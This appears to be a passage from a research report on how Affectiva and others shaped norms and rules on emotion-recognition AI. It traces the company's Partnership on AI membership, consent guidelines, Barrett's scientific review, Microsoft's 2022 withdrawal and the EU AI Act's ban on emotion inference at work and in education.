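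It is hard to establish more about Affectiva's part because PAI published its members' names but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to its policy papers, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Affectiva may have been active in meetings that had no public minutes, or it may have done little beyond joining.

### When the membership ended

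Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020), the annual report for 2019, lists Affectiva among 23 for-profit Partners. It does not include affective computing in the year's main work or the priorities for 2020, although Greene's project was already under way. El Kaliouby was still citing the membership in April 2020.

After that the company no longer appears in the sources. PAI counted 17 industry Partners in its report for 2020 and 15 a year later, in *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021). Part of the first drop may come from counting media organisations separately, and the totals do not show which Partners left.

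The undated list on Partnership on AI's old website leaves out Access Now, so it probably dates from after October 2020. It also leaves out Google and Facebook, although both remained members, and ten other companies from the earlier list of 23, including Accenture, PayPal, Salesforce and Affectiva. With so many companies missing, Affectiva's absence looks more like a departure than a clerical error.

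Partnership on AI's newer directory of industry members lists neither Affectiva nor Smart Eye. The directory's oldest entries date from July 2021, about six weeks after Smart Eye announced it was buying Affectiva. Those dates suggest that PAI moved to its new site that month. If so, Affectiva had probably left by then. The directory is weak evidence by itself, because Affectiva may have left later and PAI may have deleted its entry.

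Affectiva's membership therefore most likely ended between April 2020 and July 2021. The exact date and the reason are unknown, and Affectiva may have left before the sale. El Kaliouby's remark in 2023 that she was part of PAI is the only sign of a longer membership.

### Access Now's resignation and PAI's reply

Access Now resigned on 13 October 2020, less than three months after Greene's report came out. It complained that PAI had failed to change how companies behaved. In its letter, it also wrote that civil society groups had "an increasingly smaller role" within PAI and that companies did not consult them systematically. It found PAI's publications of little use because members disagreed too much to produce anything strong. It wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", while PAI favoured approaches based on ethics or risk. Access Now did credit PAI with useful conversations.

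Responding for PAI in VentureBeat, Lyons said that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had only been running programmes for two years. She said she already saw "incremental choices" that companies had made because of their membership. Her examples were Facebook and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes, and PAI's work on fairness and transparency, which she believed had influenced how companies handled those issues. She declined to name the companies and organisations involved in the second example. On facial recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where taking a position would do most good.

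Her point about time is reasonable, since two years is short for a body that works by agreement, but her evidence is thin. Joining a contest to detect other people's fakes is easy for a company and does not require it to change a product, and nobody outside PAI could check the fairness example without the names. Access Now's description of weak texts produced by divided members fits Greene's report closely. Access Now asked for red lines, but PAI had only asked whether there should be any for emotion-sensing AI.

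## How far did Affectiva shape the rules and norms on emotion-sensing AI?

Affectiva can be credited with shaping a rule only if the rule matches a position the company had already taken and some record connects the two, such as a citation, a response to a consultation, a seat on a committee or a participant's account. None of the cases below clearly meets all these conditions. People with ties to Affectiva helped to write ethical guidance, but under the strongest rule so far, the European Union's AI Act, workers' consent is not enough to permit emotion-sensing at work.

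### The agreement on opt-in consent

Affectiva's view of consent was common in its industry before it joined PAI. *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* (McStay, 2020) examines what people with a professional interest thought about privacy when software reads emotions without identifying anyone. McStay held 108 one-hour interviews between 2015 and 2017 and analysed the 33 that dealt with this question. Of these, 21 were with companies, six with digital rights groups, and six with lawyers, policymakers and self-regulators. He also had 21 people draw up ethical rules at a London workshop in 2016 and commissioned a survey of 2,068 people in the UK.

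McStay found a "weak consensus" in favour of privacy. The interviewees who worked with voices, faces and bodily signals all said they felt strongly about opt-in consent, and the campaigners accepted emotion-sensing if people had real control over it. Their motives differed. One global technology firm told him that clients were hesitant because they feared bad publicity, so asking permission was also good business. Several companies complained that the rules were unclear, but none wanted more legislation.

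McStay interviewed Affectiva's Gabi Zijderveld in 2016, the year before the company joined PAI. He quotes her forecast that the technology would be everywhere in perhaps five years, but on opt-in consent he quotes someone from the games company Valve. Affectiva therefore contributed to the consensus, but nothing in the study suggests that the company created it.

The exceptions came from advertising and retail, where few interviewees objected to reading people's emotions in public places if the data were not legally personal. Advertising research was Affectiva's best-established market, and the company's opt-in rule was stricter than some people in that business thought necessary.

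The public was less willing. In the survey, 50.6 per cent rejected emotion-sensing in every form, 30.7 per cent accepted it if the data were anonymous, and 8.3 per cent accepted it even when linked to their identity. The share rejecting it in every form was 31.4 per cent among people aged 18 to 24 and 66.3 per cent among those over 65. The survey asked about anonymity rather than permission, so it cannot show whether an opt-in rule would have changed anyone's mind.

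### Guidance from researchers

Researchers in affective computing held their first town hall on problematic uses of their work in September 2019 and chose ethics as the theme of their 2021 conference, according to Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*. The guidance closest to Affectiva's position came out of this period. Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, proposed twelve guidelines on communication, consent, calibration and dealing with errors. Under the heading of consent, they wanted users to:

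- opt in before any measurement starts
- be able to explain in their own words what they have agreed to
- be free to refuse without losing "consequential opportunities"

Affectiva had been asking for the opt-in since 2017. Its hiring business did not go as far as the freedom to refuse, a condition that Hernandez and colleagues conceded is hard to meet in recruitment. They also saw a problem with selling emotion recognition as a component for other firms' products, because the engineers who know its limits do not usually control how customers use it. Affectiva was in that position with HireVue.

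This document comes closest to passing the test. Nine people wrote it, including Rosalind Picard, Affectiva's co-founder, and Gretchen Greene, who wrote PAI's 2020 report. The other seven worked at Microsoft, including Daniel McDuff, a former Affectiva researcher who had written a paper with el Kaliouby on facial coding in media research. But the people who link the document to Affectiva had other employers by then, and it cites Affectiva only for its products. Informed consent was also a familiar principle in medical research long before anyone sold emotion recognition. And guidelines become a norm only when other organisations follow them, and there is no evidence here that any did.

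Affectiva had even less influence on Ong's framework. Ong mentions its software only as an example of a mature commercial product. He separated the developer of a system from its operator, the organisation that uses it, so that neither could blame the other. The developer has to show that the system is scientifically valid, and Ong wanted some independent process to check this. The operator is responsible for how it collects data and what it decides. Under this division, getting consent would not be enough for Affectiva, because it would first have to show that its scores meant what its customers took them to mean.

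The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists Taniya Mishra, once Affectiva's director of AI research, alongside Ong on the ethics committee that wrote its guidelines. She was running another company by then and did not represent Affectiva, though her experience there may have influenced the guidelines.

Picard herself became more worried. *What should we do with Emotion AI?* (Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, 2024), a panel proposal she co-wrote, quotes her as saying that some uses of the technology worry her "so deeply" that she is pulling back from many things the field could do. She wanted safeguards before going further.

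### The scientific review and the calls for a ban

Others made a stronger case against the technology. In July 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review for the Association for Psychological Science. The five, who held different theories of emotion, examined more than 1,000 studies to test the common belief that people's faces show what they feel, concentrating on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

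For each emotion, they asked how reliably people make the expected expression when they feel it, whether the expression is specific to that emotion, and whether the link holds across situations and cultures. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but according to Barrett they do so less than 30 per cent of the time. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. In Ong's summary, software is very good at detecting facial movements, but the same movement can go with many emotions, and people can show the same emotion through many movements.

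The review's criticism therefore applies to the formula that turns the movements Affectiva's software detects into a score for anger, and largely not to the movement detectors themselves.

Two organisations that had joined PAI on the same day as Affectiva drew political conclusions. One of them, the AI Now Institute, asked regulators in December 2019 to ban emotion recognition in important decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities, such as hiring. Its 2018 report had called the technology pseudoscience and linked facial coding to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. McStay called that criticism extreme, but granted that even the technology's sellers recognise that a single label rarely captures a complex emotion.

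Article 19 went further in January 2021 with *Emotional Entanglement*, a report by Vidushi Marda and Shazeda Ahmed on the Chinese market for emotion recognition. It called for a ban on developing, selling, transferring or using the technology. Such a ban would have closed all of Affectiva's markets, however carefully the company asked for consent. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) cited the report among the criticisms his field had to answer. He held that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, though they can sometimes pick up enough to be useful.

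Affectiva's main reply to its scientific critics was that their objections did not apply to how market researchers used its technology. The reply is fairly good for that use. Market researchers know what viewers are watching and can compare many people's reactions at the same second of a commercial, which gives them some of the context that a single face lacks. They can also check the scores against what viewers say they like, and the study Gratch cited found a modest link between the two. None of this helps in assessing a job applicant, who gives one interview, or a driver who frowns for reasons the software cannot detect.

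Affectiva's other defence was that it asked people's permission and turned down surveillance work. That answers the objection about spying, and it probably did limit the harm from mistakes, since a wrong score does not hurt a paid panellist. But permission does not make a reading more accurate. The calls for a ban were mostly about settings where a wrong reading matters and refusal is difficult, and Affectiva had accepted customers in one of them, hiring.

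### Microsoft's withdrawal in 2022

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age and several other attributes. New customers could no longer get these features from that day, and existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the "lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'" (InnovationAus, *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*). Her explanation is much closer to Barrett's argument than to Affectiva's. Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*, described Microsoft's decision as acknowledging some of the criticisms that activists and academics had been making for years.

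Microsoft's withdrawal was partial. It kept the technology in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, which describes surroundings to people with impaired sight, according to Fortune (2022). Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the promise covered only Azure Face, and that Microsoft had undertaken only to analyse other systems carefully.

Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition to customers in general, which Affectiva had never asked for. Affectiva wanted companies to sell it with consent. The 2021 *Guidelines* show that Microsoft's own researchers had been thinking about the risks. Two of the paper's authors had ties to Affectiva, but no source connects the paper to Microsoft's decision. The decision does not meet the first condition of the test.

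### The IEEE standard of 2024

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved work on a standard for "emulated empathy" in June 2019 and published it on 28 June 2024 as IEEE 7014, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. It gives guidance for developing, using and retiring systems that detect or imitate emotion. Companies can choose whether to follow it.

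While the work was under way, the group's chair, Ben Bland, said in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that the group's concerns included data privacy, meaningful consent and limits on the use of data. Affectiva had already argued for all three, so the timing and the broad match are consistent with Affectiva having influenced the group.

In December 2020 the group had 28 voting members and 85 interested participants, according to Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021). That article names twelve contributors, including Bland and McStay, but doesn't give their employers. Bland's own account names a few more. Neither mentions el Kaliouby, Picard or Zijderveld, but most of the participants remain unnamed, so someone from Affectiva may have been among them.

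The industry did have a voice in Bland, who had come to the subject through a Belfast startup that estimated people's moods from bodily signals. He said in Pondering AI's *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland* that the firm did not survive the pandemic. In February 2026, IEEE approved a follow-on standard for general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or co-pilot.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025 the EU has banned the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

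The Act covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is outside the ban. Detecting an obvious expression such as a smile is also outside it, unless someone uses the smile to infer an emotion. It is therefore debatable whether the ban covers a product like HireVue's, which scored facial movements while the company denied reading emotions.

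The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Under them, "workplace" includes recruitment, so an employer may not analyse candidates' emotions in a video interview. The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception does not cover monitoring general stress levels, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. Software that infers mood from written text alone is outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. In his interview with Pondering AI, Bland noted the related weakness that a chatbot could show an employer that someone's words had become more negative without ever reporting "40% anger".

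Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but generally counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Whoever uses it must also inform the people it analyses. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties for such systems to December 2027 at the latest, but not the duty to inform people.

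| Setting | EU AI Act | Affectiva's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | Bans inferring emotions | Supplied software to firms that ranked candidates |
| Advertising tests | Allows it, with a duty to inform viewers | Asked viewers to opt in |
| A private driver's mood | Allows it, with a duty to inform the driver | Sold to carmakers and called for opt-in consent |
| Driver fatigue | Does not treat fatigue as an emotion | Sold to carmakers |
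| Police and border checks | Allows it as high-risk, with exceptions to the duty to inform | Refused the work |

The Act is stricter than Affectiva was on hiring, where an applicant's consent makes no difference, because, according to its preamble, employers and schools have power over the people they would be analysing. It is looser on police and border work, where it permits uses that Affectiva turned down. In advertising, the Act requires that people be told, whereas Affectiva asked their permission, although data protection law may also require consent.

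The history of the ban also suggests that the pressure for it came from groups other than Affectiva. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, mostly just required users of emotion recognition to tell people about it. Two months later the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban with a few exceptions, mainly for health and research. In May 2022 Article 19, Access Now and other groups campaigned jointly for a full ban. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, work and education, but the final text kept the ban only for work and education.

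The influence of Barrett's review is clearer. The preamble lists the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and her colleagues had used the same three terms, in the same order, for the weaknesses in the research. The preamble does not cite the review, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The campaigners' influence is harder to measure, because they asked for much more than they got and others were asking too.

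The sources contain no comparable trace of Affectiva, whether a consultation response, a citation or a participant's account. The company may have lobbied through Smart Eye or a trade association, and the exclusion of fatigue benefits Smart Eye, which makes driver-monitoring systems. But carmakers and road safety bodies had the same interest, so this benefit is not evidence that Smart Eye asked for the wording.

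Since January 2020, an Illinois law has required employers to explain how AI will assess a video interview and to get the applicant's consent before using it. That is closer to Affectiva's consent rule than anything in the EU Act, but again nothing on record connects the law to the company.

### Smart Eye and el Kaliouby since 2025

The Act threatens little of Smart Eye's main business. Other EU rules create demand for it by requiring all new cars to have a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. Because these warnings are mandatory, they leave less room for the opt-in that Affectiva wanted everywhere. The duty to inform does, however, apply to reading a driver's mood.

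El Kaliouby has moved into investment, co-founding Blue Tulip Ventures, which backs AI startups. The sources contain no comment from her or Smart Eye on the EU's ban. Her latest recorded view on hiring is from October 2024, less than four months before the ban took effect. She defended the aim of using emotion AI to reduce bias in interviews.
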